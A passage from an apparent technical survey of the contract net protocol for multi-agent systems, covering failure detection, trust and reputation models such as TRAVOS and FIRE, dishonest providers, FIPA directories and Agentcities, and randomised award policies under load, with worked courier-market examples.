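With short tasks and plenty of providers, the service kept average completion times within 1% of those in the failure-free runs, despite the deaths. Its advantage over timeout and retry was greatest for long tasks in deep trees. Timeout and retry took six to seven times as long as the failure-free runs, while the service took at most 1.6 to 2.16 times as long.

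Timeout and retry did better in one setting, with short tasks and only 16 providers, especially when the tree had just two levels. A short task lasted only about twice the interval between polls, so detecting a failure early saved little time. Early detection also sent more initiators back to compete for already scarce providers. In deeper trees, rescuing orphaned work offset these disadvantages, and the two methods performed about equally. The longest completion time was shorter with the service in every setting, which matters to a customer with a fixed deadline.

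A rough calculation shows why depth and lifetime matter so much. In the four-level tree, let a task take time D once its inputs are ready. The eight providers at the bottom are each needed for D, the four above them for 2D, and the two above those for 3D, because a provider has to stay alive while it waits for results. That adds up to 22D for the tree, compared with 2D for a tree with one initiator and two providers. If providers die at a constant rate, the chance that at least one dies during the first attempt is:

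| Average lifetime | Two-level tree | Four-level tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10D | 18% | 89% |
| 50D | 4% | 36% |
| 100D | 2% | 20% |

At a lifetime of 10D, an average of 2.2 providers fail in the four-level tree. Under timeout and retry, each failure can start its own cascade, and every restart allows time for more providers to fail.

Plain timeout and retry is a weak baseline, however, because its agents don't warn their customers about delays or clean up orphaned work. The experiments show that the service beats the simplest method, but a contract net with progress reports might achieve part of the same improvement without a central monitor.

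### What agents' owners would have to accept

The service requires little work from programmers, since an agent only has to answer polls and obey instructions to cancel a task and announce it again. Polling also adds little load. Dellarocas and Klein gave no message counts, but at two polls per short task, a four-level tree would need about 44 polls and 44 answers. Long tasks polled at the same interval would need ten times as many.

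This approach requires much more of the agents' owners. To know which customer to alert, the service must either monitor the agents' messages or consult a notary that records every contract. A courier firm would therefore reveal to an outsider which carriers it hires, for whom, and perhaps at what price. Dellarocas and Klein also relied on an authority to certify each agent's identity and a server to track its performance. They wanted the service to have enough legitimacy to cancel tasks and even kill agents, which ordinary agents can't do to their peers. All the owners would have to trust the same operator, and if that operator ran its own couriers, its rivals would have good reason to object.

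The service could also be wrong, since an agent may be unreachable but still working. Chebolu, Mallick and Rana (2026), in *SPEAR*, describe such a case in a system that audits blockchain programs and assigns tasks by contract net. A network fault cuts off an agent that is repairing a test. A central controller would time out and restart the repair, wasting part of the budget for language-model calls. Their agent instead carries on and reports when the connection returns. Dellarocas and Klein's network was reliable, so this kind of mistake could not occur there. In an open market, a false alarm could get a working courier removed from the directory and leave a customer with two couriers for one crate.

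The opposite mistake can also occur. C2's program may answer every poll while its van is broken down on the motorway, because a poll tests only whether the program is running. Detecting a provider that answers polls but does no work requires a record of its past results, and such a record matters more when providers are dishonest. The experiments also did not cover a crash of the service itself, which Dellarocas and Klein left for later work.

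### When the initiator dies instead

Smith believed that no single node's failure could completely block negotiation. That is true of the network as a whole, but each task still depends on one initiator to collect the bids. Noack and colleagues tested what happens without the initiator, using the same simulated team destroying stationary targets. They varied the numbers of agents and targets from 10 to 100 and measured completed tasks, messages, the length of the bidding and the total time.

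Besides the contract net and the extended protocol with its two rounds of bidding, they tested three alternatives:

- The **distributed contract net**, which Cano and Carbo proposed in 2006, has no central role after the announcement. Every agent sends its bid to all the others, and each works out the same ranking, so the winner knows that it has won.
- The **Simple protocol** is a contract net in which busy agents may bid and the winner doesn't report its result.
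- The **Hybrid protocol** starts as an ordinary contract net and switches to the distributed version when an agent fails to get a response.

In one test, an attack destroyed the initiator just after it announced a task. The table gives results for a 100% chance of destruction and equal numbers of agents and tasks. Completion rates are averages over all team sizes, and message counts are for 100 agents and 100 tasks.

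| Protocol | Tasks completed, initiator destroyed | Messages, no losses | Messages, initiator destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net | 0% | 19,592 | 9,716 |
| Extended | 0% | 40,158 | 10,006 |
| Simple | 0% | 20,100 | 10,006 |
| Distributed | 90.7% | 997,790 | 326,578 |
| Hybrid | 87.3% | 30,108 | 312,022 |

In the three protocols that scored zero, providers sent their bids to an agent that no longer existed. The distributed version kept working because it didn't need the initiator after the announcement. However, it needed almost 10,000 messages per task when there were no losses, compared with fewer than 200 for the contract net. The Hybrid protocol avoided most of that traffic in safe conditions but completed slightly fewer tasks under attack, probably because switching took time.

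The lower message counts under attack fit a team that loses one agent with each task announced, and don't show that the protocols became more efficient. If n agents are left, the initiator announces the task to the other n − 1 before it fails, and each of those n − 1 survivors sends its bid to n − 2 others, which makes (n − 1)² messages. As the team shrinks from 100 agents to one, these add up to 328,350, within 1% of the measured figure. So the distributed protocol completed nine tasks in ten even though almost no agents were left by the end.

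In the other test, the provider was destroyed after the award, and its task stayed undone under every protocol. This happened because no agent in the simulation had a deadline for results, but FIPA's standard doesn't require one either. Noack and colleagues suggested adding a timeout or, to avoid long waits, sentinels like those of Dellarocas and Klein. Since an enemy could destroy the sentinels too, they also mentioned teams of agents that watch for failed sentinels and recruit replacements.

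### Detecting failures without a central service

Designers still have no settled way to handle providers that fail mid-job. In *Exception handling in multi-agent oriented programming*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods for designing groups of agents neglect such failures and leave programmers to improvise. They propose making particular agents in an organisation explicitly responsible for reporting a problem and for dealing with it. This suits a company's own agents better than a market of independent agents, where nobody can assign responsibilities.

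Agents can monitor each other for failures even if they are strangers. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) proposes that agents regularly pass on lists of the peers they have recently been in contact with. If an agent stays silent for long enough, the others begin to suspect that it has failed, and the suspicion spreads without a central monitor.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, built a similar method into a system for language-model agents with different owners. Each agent periodically contacts another. If it gets no answer, it asks several others to try, and if they all fail, it declares the agent dead after a timeout and tells the rest. An agent that learns of its own removal simply announces itself again. Over reliable connections, the expected time to detect a crash is

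```
T × e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58 T
```

where T is the interval between checks. Checking once a minute would therefore reveal a crash in about 95 seconds on average, however many agents there are.

PANDA also recruits backup agents before the work starts, and can give the same subtask to several agents and keep the first good answer. With n agents on a subtask, it survives n − 1 failures, at up to n times the work. In tests on questions that take several steps to answer, the system completed every task despite injected faults. PANDA chooses agents by skill and workload, without asking for offers, so the result isn't a test of the contract net. But a contract net could use PANDA's method of detecting failures, which doesn't depend on how the agents got their jobs. As in any system that relies on reports from peers, a dishonest agent can report a healthy rival dead.

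Christie, Chopra and Singh (2022), in *Mandrake*, object to leaving fault tolerance to the infrastructure. An automatic acknowledgement shows that a message arrived, but not that the agent accepted or acted on it. They define a fault as the failure of an expected message to arrive, and let the agent that expected it decide how long to wait and what to do. In their example, a doctor sends a prescription to a pharmacist and a copy to the patient. If the medicine doesn't come, the patient can take the copy to the pharmacist without going back to the doctor.

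In the flood example, Radar would send a copy of its data to Mapper. If Forecaster then crashed at 10:30, Mapper could pass the data to the second forecaster and save an hour. Mapper would still need a timeout or a poll to discover the crash. Christie and colleagues supported their approach with a conceptual comparison, so they reported no completion times to set beside those of Dellarocas and Klein. Forecaster's owner might also refuse to let Radar share its data, since Mapper could then hire Radar directly next time.

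## Providers that promise more than they deliver

Polling can detect a provider that has crashed, but not one that is running normally and was never going to do the work. Dellarocas and Klein described an agent that tells the directory it has every skill, answers every call for proposals with an offer to finish almost instantly, wins, and then returns a wrong result or nothing. A bug could cause the same behavior. Dellarocas and Klein expected this one agent to end up with many, if not all, of the system's tasks.

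Suppose an eleventh courier, C11, offers to carry Shop's crate for £1 in one hour. Shop adds £3 per hour to each price, so C11 scores £4, against £82 for C2. Shop awards the job to C11, waits, hears nothing and calls for proposals again. C11 makes the same offer and wins again. If Shop only times out and retries, it will choose C11 every time, because the score depends only on what each bidder promises.

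Honest bidders cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose every courier would take 10 hours, and their estimates are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The shortest of seven estimates averages 7.3 hours, and the shortest of 100 averages 5.0. An initiator that takes the fastest offer therefore picks the courier that underestimated the most, and that underestimate grows, on average, with the number of couriers it asks.

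### Weighting a proposal by its chance of success

The initiator can correct for this if it has an estimate of the probability p that a bidder will deliver. When the job is worth V and the initiator pays in advance, the expected value of a proposal is

```
p × V − price
```

Take a job worth 30 and two bids, one of 10 from a provider with a 0.6 chance of success and one of 14 from a provider with a 0.95 chance:

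| Price | Chance of success | Value if the provider delivers | Expected value, paid in advance | Expected value, paid on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 16 | 14.5 | 15.2 |

The cheaper bid looks better at face value but is worth little more than half as much once the initiator allows for failure. To win, that bidder would need a chance of success above 0.82, or above 0.76 if the initiator pays on delivery. Payment on delivery also makes C11's fraud unprofitable, although it wouldn't stop an agent that wants to sabotage the market. It moves the risk to the provider, whose customer may refuse to pay.

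The estimate of p can come from a record of past jobs. TRAVOS, a trust model that Patel (2007) helped to develop, counts each job as a success or a failure. As Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, explain, it then uses a beta distribution to estimate the chance that the next job will succeed. If all values of p are equally likely at the outset, s successes and f failures give

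```
p = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

A provider with 18 successes and no failures has an estimated chance of success of 0.95, and one with two successes and one failure has 0.6, as in the two bids above. A provider with no record gets 0.5. If C11 offers to do the job for free, its first proposal is worth 15, which beats 14.5. After one failure its estimated chance falls to a third, and a free offer is worth only 10. C11 can therefore win one job from each customer and fail it. If 100 customers keep separate records, C11 can fail 100 jobs, so customers have good reason to share their records.

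### Six agents that choose by different rules

*Trusting Agents for Trusting Electronic Societies* (Falcone, Barber and colleagues, 2005) includes an experiment that tests several ways of judging providers in a contract net. Six agents, each with a list of tasks, take turns announcing a task and choosing among the offers. An agent may also choose to do the task itself.

Each agent has an ability score for each task and a single willingness score, all between 0 and 1. The number of attempts an agent makes at a task is its willingness times ten, rounded up. Each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the agent's ability, and the agent must succeed a set number of times, usually three, to complete the task. The environment, which changes during the run, raises or lowers each agent's ability on each task.

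Ability and willingness both matter. Ignoring the environment, an agent with an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.2 makes only two attempts, so it can never finish. An agent with an ability of 0.5 and a willingness of 0.8 makes eight attempts and finishes 86% of the time.

An initiator scored a point for each task that its chosen provider completed. These are the average scores over 250 simulations of 100 tasks, in a harder version that needed five successes:

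| Rule for choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.2 |
| Highest ability | 40.6 |
| Highest willingness | 48.0 |
| Statistical: best past success rate | 49.9 |
| Cognitive: ability and willingness | 57.1 |
| Cognitive: ability, willingness and environment | 61.4 |

Under the statistical rule, the initiator could use the first half of each run to try out every agent, and only the second half counted. The cognitive rules combined their inputs in a small weighted network. They had a large advantage because the initiator knew every agent's true ability and willingness. Falcone and colleagues admitted that the result was predictable, so they added errors to this knowledge. The cognitive rule still beat the statistical one with errors of up to 40%.

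That is less reassuring than it sounds, because all the offers in the experiment were truthful. Random errors make some agents look better and others worse, but a liar's errors always make it look better. C11 would claim an ability and a willingness of 1, and the cognitive rule would put it at or near the top of the list. Of the rules in the table, only the statistical one would let an agent learn to avoid C11. That rule was at a disadvantage because it kept one average for each agent, even though abilities differed from task to task.

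Another experiment added prices. Each agent asked for roughly the average of its ability and willingness, up to 90. The initiator earned 100 for a completed task and paid half the price at the award and half on success. The rule that multiplied trust by the potential gain and subtracted the cost earned the most, although it completed fewer tasks than the rule based on trust alone. Always taking the cheapest offer did worst. This supports the formula above, but prices in the experiment reflected the agents' quality, which C11's wouldn't.

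Falcone and colleagues also had providers send progress reports, some more often than others. An initiator could withdraw a job that was going badly and announce it again. Initiators did significantly better when they preferred providers that reported often, but a dishonest provider could falsify its reports.

Osman, Sierra and colleagues proposed a compromise between relying on records and relying on self-description. A provider states how confident it is in its own capabilities, and the customer works out how far to trust that statement.

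### How FIRE combines four kinds of evidence

Huynh and colleagues designed a model called FIRE for systems that agents can join and leave at any time. In such a system a customer may have no dealings of its own to go on, so FIRE draws on four sources:

- **Interaction trust** comes from the customer's own ratings of the provider.
- **Role-based trust** comes from rules written by the customer's owner, for example that agents with the same owner are honest with each other.
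- **Witness reputation** comes from other customers. By default, the customer asks two acquaintances, and each either sends its ratings or names two more agents to ask, up to five steps away.
- **Certified reputation** comes from signed references that the provider collects from past customers and presents itself.

Ratings run from −1 to +1. For each source that uses ratings, FIRE takes an average in which recent ratings count more:

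```
T = Σ(w × v) / Σw,   where w = e^(−t/λ)
```

Here v is a rating and t is its age. In Huynh and colleagues' tests λ was about 7.2 rounds, so a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. Each average also gets a reliability between 0 and 1, which with their settings is

```
ρ = (1 − 0.5^Σw) × (1 − d/2)
```

where d is the weighted average distance of the ratings from T. Reliability rises as recent ratings accumulate and falls when they disagree. The overall trust value is then

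```
Σ(W × ρ × T) / Σ(W × ρ)
```

W is the importance of the source, set at 2 for the customer's own experience and for role rules, 1 for witnesses, and 0.5 for references.

In the courier market, Shop might have the following evidence about C2, and no role rule that applies:

| Source | Ratings | T | ρ | W × ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own experience | +1 five rounds ago, −0.2 now | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
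| Witnesses | two of +0.4 now | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| References | three of +0.9 now | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The overall value is 0.41. C2's positive references carry the least weight because C2 chose which ones to show. A courier that fails half the time can collect ten perfect references in about 20 jobs.

The result is an expected rating, not a probability, so Shop would have to convert it before using it in the formula for expected value.

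### FIRE in a changing population

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulation with 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. A service was worth between −10 and 10 to the customer, and less if the provider was far away. Customers picked a nearby provider by its trust value, without bids or prices, so the simulation tested the trust model, not a contract net. One group of 500 customers used FIRE, another chose at random, and a third used SPORAS, which merges everyone's ratings into a central score for each provider.

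With a fixed population, customers using FIRE gained an average of 5.5 from their tenth service, while those using SPORAS gained 3.6. After 20 rounds, SPORAS based each judgement on about 28 ratings, compared with four for FIRE. But a rating from a customer near a provider is a poor guide to what a distant customer will get, and FIRE gives more weight to a customer's own experience.

The references were surprisingly useful. In a separate run, customers with only their own experience and witnesses gained 2.6 from their tenth service, while those that also had references gained 5.9. But the providers in the simulation passed on real ratings and had no accomplices to write false ones.

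Huynh and colleagues then changed the population as the simulation ran. In one test, up to 2% of the providers left after each round and new ones replaced them, so a provider stayed for at least 50 rounds on average. FIRE's average gain stayed around 6. When each provider instead had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, such as from good to bad, FIRE's gain fell to about 4, while SPORAS did no better than random choice. With these and four other kinds of change at once, FIRE's gain stayed between 4 and 5, and SPORAS again did no better than random choice.

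When up to 5% of the customers changed each round, SPORAS had one advantage over FIRE, because its new customers could use the central scores immediately while FIRE's had to find witnesses first. FIRE still did better overall.

These tests are good evidence that FIRE can handle bad providers and providers that get worse, but they don't show whether it can handle lying, because all the agents reported their ratings honestly. Huynh and colleagues called this assumption of honesty unrealistic for an open system and left false reports for later work.

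### What a newcomer has to pay

A record protects customers from C11, but it also shuts out an honest provider that has just arrived. Suppose a newcomer competes for jobs worth 30 against the established provider that bids 14, whose proposals have an expected value of 14.5. Under the beta formula, the newcomer has to bid below the following prices to win:

| Jobs done, no failures | Estimated chance | Price limit |
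|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 13.0 |

If each job costs the newcomer 9, it loses at least 13 on its first three jobs before it can make a profit. A large firm can treat this as an advertising expense, but a small one may not be able to afford it.

FIRE can't give a trust value to a provider that nobody has rated. Huynh and colleagues suggested that the newcomer join an organisation that vouches for its members, as a car manufacturer does for authorised dealers, so that customers can apply a role rule. *Trust-based service provider selection in open environments* (Billhardt, Hermoso and colleagues, 2007) treated the choice of a provider as a question of trust. The same four researchers, a group in Madrid, later analysed how an organisation's internal structure could support this choice (Hermoso, Centeno and colleagues,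 2008). With a taxonomy of roles, for example, a customer could judge a new refrigerated carrier by the record of other refrigerated carriers until the new one has its own record.

Customers can also try unknown providers on purpose. In the FIRE simulation, a customer chose between its most trusted provider and a random unknown one, each with a probability proportional to e^(R/θ), where R is the gain it expected from that provider and θ is a "temperature" that falls over time. A customer that expects a gain of 6 from its trusted provider and 0 from an unknown one tries the unknown one 23% of the time at a temperature of 5, but only 0.25% of the time at a temperature of 1. This suits a customer that is new to the market, but older customers will rarely try a provider that arrives late.

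### False reports

When agents share records, C11 can corrupt them with false reports. Suppose C11 has just failed to deliver Shop's crate, and Shop rates it −1. Five accomplices then act as witnesses and each report +1. Under FIRE's default settings, Shop's own experience has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the witnesses have a weight of 0.97, so the ratings almost cancel out and C11's trust value is −0.02. Ten false references would raise it to 0.19, making C11 look mildly trustworthy even though it has only ever failed Shop.

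Shop's own experience can eventually outweigh the false reports, because it can reach a weight of 2 while witnesses and references together can't exceed 1.5. It would take at least two recent failures to bring the value back below zero. A customer that has never dealt with C11 has only the false reports to rely on.

After dealing with a provider, a customer using TRAVOS compares the result with what each witness reported, and gives less weight in future to witnesses whose reports didn't match. This can't help with the first report from a new witness, and an accomplice could gain trust by reporting accurately on other couriers before it lies about C11.

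Jurca and Faltings instead use payments to encourage honest reports. Brokers buy reports from agents and sell reputation information back to them, with payments set so that agents who report incorrectly gradually lose money. Huynh and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only reports of 0 (cheating) or 1 (cooperating) and may fail for finer ratings. Customers would also have to trust the brokers. *QoS-based Service Selection and Ranking with Trust and Reputation Management* deals with the same problem in web services, where the selection method has to detect false ratings from both providers and users.

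### Agents that come back under a new name

The threat of expulsion does little to deter an agent that can rejoin the next day. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as it has the money, and returns with a new identity and a clean record.

Under the beta formula, taking a new name benefits any provider whose record is worse than no record at all. One success and three failures give an estimated chance of success of 0.33, and a new name raises it to 0.5. SPORAS removes this benefit by starting every newcomer at the lowest possible reputation. But customers then can't tell an honest newcomer from a known cheat, and the newcomer's first jobs become even less profitable.

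A provider with a good record has more to lose. If the established provider above takes its 14 and does nothing, it saves the 9 that the job would have cost. Rebuilding 18 successes under a new name would cost it about 49 in total, because it would have to accept prices below 14. It therefore loses money by cheating one customer, but if it cheats six at once, before any of them can warn the others, it gains 54, which is more than it loses. A provider could also build its record on small jobs and cheat on a large one, since the formula counts all jobs equally.

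The identity authority and performance records that Dellarocas and Klein relied on would apply to each type of agent, and an agent's type is harder to change than its name. A new copy of C11's program would then inherit C11's record of failures. However, an honest owner running the same program would inherit that record too, and somebody would have to decide when two programs count as the same type. Dellarocas and Klein did not test this idea or their plan to exile agents that repeatedly miss their agreed cost, quality or deadline.

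### Checking abilities before the contract

Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish trust that an agent works out for itself, as with FIRE, from trust that comes from the rules of the protocol. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, put the checks into the protocol. They objected that FIPA's contract net has no way to verify an agent's abilities beyond the agent's own report. Their replacement has ten steps:

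| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer searches a directory, the Agent Name Service, for agents with the abilities it needs |
| 2 | It ranks them by fit, security credentials, reputation, cost and risk |
| 3–5 | It opens encrypted sessions with the best candidates, which identify themselves and describe their abilities in detail |
| 6 | It accepts one candidate and rejects the others |
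| 7 | The chosen provider signs a binding commitment |
| 8 | The provider does the work while the customer monitors its quality |
| 9 | The customer accepts the result or aborts |
| 10 | The agents and the directory update their records, including the provider's reputation |

As in the contract net with confirmation, a provider commits only after the customer has chosen it. The main addition is attestation, or evidence that the provider can do what it claims. This may be a certificate from a trusted authority, the results of monitored test jobs, past performance, or a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The customer also checks whether the provider's offer matches the request in format and meaning, and whether the provider has the capacity, security and time to carry it out.

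In Huang and colleagues' example, a legal agent needs a confidential contract translated from English into French within 24 hours. It finds four translators. It rejects the cheapest because its security is too weak, and passes over a fast one for a government-certified service that costs more but guarantees legal accuracy. The chosen translator signs a commitment with penalty clauses, delivers on time and gains reputation.

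All four translators in the example are what they claim to be, so the example shows how the steps work but doesn't test them against fraud. Huang and colleagues also published reference code and analysed possible threats, from replayed messages to compromised agents. Neither that analysis nor the example measures how many false claims the checks would catch or how much delay they would add.

Certificates would make it much harder for C11 to claim every skill, and they could help an honest newcomer, which might pay for a test instead of doing three jobs at a loss. Other claims are harder to attest. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an agent holds a secret key, but it is hard to see how one could show that an agent will translate an unseen contract accurately. In Falcone and colleagues' terms, attestation provides evidence mostly of ability and little of willingness. A translator could do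 its best on the test jobs and neglect the paid ones, and the customer would find out only at step 9. The signed commitment would then help the customer claim the penalty, if someone outside the protocol could make the translator pay.

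## Choosing among thousands of providers

A customer can only check or rate a provider that it has found. Shop's owner could type in the names of ten couriers, but when thousands of agents come and go, Shop needs a directory. It also has to decide how many of the agents it finds are worth asking.

### The directory facilitator

FIPA requires every agent platform, the software environment in which a group of agents runs, to have a directory facilitator. FIPA (2001) described this as a yellow pages service. Agents register descriptions of their services, change or remove them whenever they like, and search for other agents. In simplified form, C2's entry might look like this:

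```
(df-agent-description
  :name        C2
  :services    (set (service-description
                  :type        parcel-delivery
                  :properties  (set (property :name area

:value Bristol))))
  :protocols   (set fipa-contract-net)
  :ontologies  (set courier-terms)
  :languages   (set fipa-sl)
  :lease-time  24 hours)
```

The protocols, ontologies (shared vocabularies) and languages show another agent how to talk to C2.

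To search, Shop sends a template with the same fields, filling in only those it wants to match, such as the service type and the area. An entry matches if it contains everything in the template. The comparison is literal, so a search for "parcel-delivery" misses an agent that registered as "courier". Shop can't search for prices under £100, so it has to put that condition in its call for proposals. Nearly all the fields are optional, and a courier that leaves out its area won't appear in any search that specifies one.

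The directory returns the matching entries, and Shop copies the agents' names into the receiver field of its call. Shop should search again before each new call, because the list may have changed. FIPA let agents refuse requests even for services they had advertised, and warned that a directory cannot guarantee the accuracy of its entries.

The 2001 specification had no expiry date for entries, so a crashed courier could stay on the list indefinitely. The later format, shown in Dominic Greenwood's 2004 slides on FIPA, includes a lease time. According to the specification for Apache River, a separate toolkit for networked services, the advantage of a lease is that it runs out even if its holder has failed and can't cancel it. With a 24-hour lease, a crashed courier stays on the list for about 12 hours on average. A one-hour lease cuts that to 30 minutes, but 1,000 couriers then send 24,000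 renewals a day instead of 1,000.

Directories can also register with each other. A directory that receives a search checks its own entries first, then passes the search to the directories it is linked to. Shop can limit how far the search travels and how many results it returns. *Distributed Directories of Web Services*, by Schumacher, de Oliveira e Sousa and colleagues, describes a later system that adds a time limit. Its directories also ignore duplicate searches that arrive by different routes. Several directories may still return the same courier, so the initiator has to remove duplicates before it sends its call.

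### What happened in Agentcities

Agentcities tried this on the public internet. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the plan was a worldwide network of FIPA platforms that would run continuously. Each platform would offer services for one real city, and agents would find those services through linked directory facilitators.

The network opened in October 2001 with 14 platforms. About six months later, Willmott, Dale and colleagues, in *The Agentcities Network Architecture*, counted 41 in 21 countries, running 12 different implementations of agent software. CORDIS reports that the project built a test suite to help get these working together, and that the experience helped FIPA refine its standard.

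In practice, the network used central directories. One regularly contacted every platform to check whether it was running, and two others collected lists of agents and services from the platforms that answered. Willmott and colleagues gave some reasons for dissatisfaction with FIPA's linked directories. The directories pass on searches but don't copy entries, so results are current but searches can be slow. They also organise entries by agent instead of by service. Version 1.3.3 of one toolkit, FIPA-OS, could not link directories on different platforms. In *Lookup agent*, Duzlevski got round this with an agent that registered with each foreign directory and searched on behalf of the others.

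Checking the platforms was worthwhile because the original 14 had been running for an average of 122 of the first 166 days, or just under three-quarters of the time. If outages were independent, a customer that needed a venue, a caterer and a bank on three such platforms would find all three running only about 40% of the time.

In *Using Agent Platforms for Service Composition* (2004), Poggi, Tomaiuolo and Turci reported that the network had 160 registered platforms, 80 of which had been active in the previous few weeks. The central directories had become a weakness because the agent and service directories failed whenever the platform directory did. Adding a new platform also required a person to visit a website. The project was therefore developing a peer-to-peer directory.

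It had also built a working demonstration. An agent called the Event Organizer searched a marketplace for venues and services, negotiated terms, and auctioned tickets for the finished event. A separate agent planning someone's evening out discovered the event and bid for tickets. The marketplace used its own negotiation and auction services, so the demonstration didn't test the contract net.

The marketplace also worked only because buyers and sellers had agreed on an ontology beforehand. It could not match an offer with a request that described the same thing in different terms, and most of the agents could not learn new terms while running. Agentcities provides useful evidence about keeping a directory up to date across many owners, but it was never large or busy enough to show what happens when thousands of initiators compete for the same providers.

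### A million calls before the first answer

Suppose 1,000 initiators each find 1,000 suitable providers and call all of them. They send a million calls before any provider answers. If every provider proposes and each initiator picks one winner, the total comes to just over three million messages. Calling fewer providers reduces this in proportion:

| Each initiator calls | Calls | All messages | Calls each provider receives |
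|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,001,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 at random | 20,000 | 61,000 | 20 on average |
| The same 20 as everyone else | 20,000 | 61,000 | 1,000 for those 20, none for the rest |

If a courier needs a tenth of a second to work out a price, it needs 100 seconds to answer 1,000 calls for proposals and two seconds to answer 20. With 1,000 calls each, most couriers would therefore miss a short deadline for some of their replies.

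Calling only a random sample of providers loses little quality, as with the 100 providers in the chemical-emergency simulation. With 20 calls, the chance of reaching at least one of the best 10% of providers is 88%, but with five calls it is only 41%. Sampling works badly for rare skills. If only 20 of the 1,000 couriers can carry dangerous chemicals, a random 20 will miss all of them about two-thirds of the time. Shop should therefore search the directory for the skill first, then sample from the matches.

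An initiator can easily end up in the table's last row by accident. It can use FIPA's limit on search results to get a sample, but the 2001 specification has no rule about which matches a directory should return. If the directory always returns the first 20 it finds, every initiator that asks for 20 gets the same ones. It is safer to request a longer list and choose from it at random.

Calling providers known from earlier jobs has a similar drawback. Their records make their promises easier to judge, but a courier with a good record has probably earned it with many customers, who will all call it again. Newcomers get no calls. A list with a few proven couriers and a larger random sample would reduce both problems.

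### Why the best bidder gets too much work

*Adaptive Manager-side Control Policy in Contract Net Protocol for Massively Multi-Agent Systems* (Sugawara, Kurihara and colleagues, 2008) simulated a market with 10,000 initiators and 500 providers. The agents were scattered over a grid, and a message took 1 to 14 ticks of the simulator's clock, depending on distance. Every task was the same size, but the fastest providers finished one in 20 ticks and the slowest in 100. Together the providers could handle about 9.9 tasks per tick.

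Each initiator with a task asked 20 randomly chosen providers for bids. A provider's bid was how long it promised to take, given the work already in its queue. It could bid for many tasks at once, and it didn't account for its pending bids when working out that time. If it won several tasks, it queued up to 20 and dropped the rest.

The best bidder gets overloaded because it keeps bidding before it learns whether its earlier bids have won. At a load of nine tasks per tick, initiators send out 180 calls per tick, or 0.36 per provider. A bid takes about 7 ticks on average to arrive, and the award takes about as long to come back. In that time the provider answers about five more calls, each time assuming that it will win none of the others. If it is the best bidder in several of these negotiations, it wins them all, and most of its promises turn out to be wrong. Reserving capacity for each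 bid would keep the promises accurate but leave providers idle whenever they lost.

Sugawara and colleagues changed the initiator's side instead. Their initiators did not always take the best bid, but chose bidder i with probability

```
Pr(i) = (1 / b_i^k) / Σ (1 / b^k)
```

where b is a promised finishing time and the sum runs over all the bids. The number k controls the randomness. At k = 0 every bidder has the same chance, and as k grows the choice gets closer to always taking the best bid.

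An invented example shows the trade-off. Three idle providers, A, B and C, promise to finish a task in 40, 50 and 80 ticks. The last two columns give the average time to completion when one initiator has a task, and when ten initiators receive these bids at the same moment:

| k | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | One task | Ten tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57 | 142 |
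| 1 | 43% | 35% | 22% | 52 | 130 |
| 3 | 61% | 31% | 8% | 46 | 137 |
| 6 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 43 | 162 |
| Always the best bid | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40 | 220 |

A lone initiator should take the best bid. When ten initiators all do so, provider A has to work through ten tasks while B and C are idle, and the average wait is 220 ticks, longer than if the initiators chose providers at random.

An initiator can do this purely to get its own task done sooner. If the other nine all choose A, the tenth would wait an average of 220 ticks there, but B would finish its task in 50. However, an initiator can't see how many others are about to choose.

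### When randomness helps and when it hurts

In the simulation, always taking the best bid gave the shortest completion times when the load was below 3 tasks per tick or above 10. In between, some randomness was better, and choosing k to suit the load improved completion times by up to about 30%.

Randomness hurts at low loads because the queues are nearly empty, so a random award sends some tasks to slower providers without avoiding much waiting. Above 10 tasks per tick, work arrives faster than the providers can do it, and randomness probably fails to help because hardly any provider has spare time.

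A real initiator doesn't know the load on the whole market, so Sugawara and colleagues had it ask for each provider's queue length along with the bid. It then averaged the answers and set k accordingly:

| Load, tasks per tick | Average queue reported | k |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Up to 0.05 | Always the best bid |
| 3 to 5 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 6 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.15 to 1.2 | 3 |
| 9 to 10 | 1.2 to 2 | 6 |
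| Above 10 | Above 2 | Always the best bid |

Sugawara and colleagues tested this with a load that rose in steps from 0.1 to 11 and then fell again. Initiators that used the queue lengths did slightly better than those that knew the true load. The researchers thought this was because the queues reflect small local variations that a global average hides.

The improvement didn't come from dropping more tasks. Late in the busiest period, at 11 tasks per tick, every policy dropped about 10% of them. That was close to the minimum possible, because the providers could do only 9.9 of every 11 tasks no matter how they were awarded.

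The same group had earlier varied the number of providers each initiator called, from 5 to 50. Small numbers worked badly only when the load was extremely low, although the group had expected this to happen more widely because the call might miss the capable providers. In busier markets, larger numbers tended to concentrate tasks on a few good providers, so calling everyone can lead to worse awards as well as more messages. The group also let each initiator learn which providers were fastest and call those. This did not improve performance as they had hoped, perhaps because many initiators learned to prefer the same providers.

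The thresholds in the table come from this one simulation, with three runs per setting, and a market with different delays or task sizes would need its own thresholds. The method also relies on providers answering honestly. At k = 3, a provider that halves its promised time gets eight times the weight in the draw, and it can report an empty queue as easily as its real one. Randomness limits the damage a little, because a dishonest provider no longer wins every task it bids for.

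### Searching by capability in 2026

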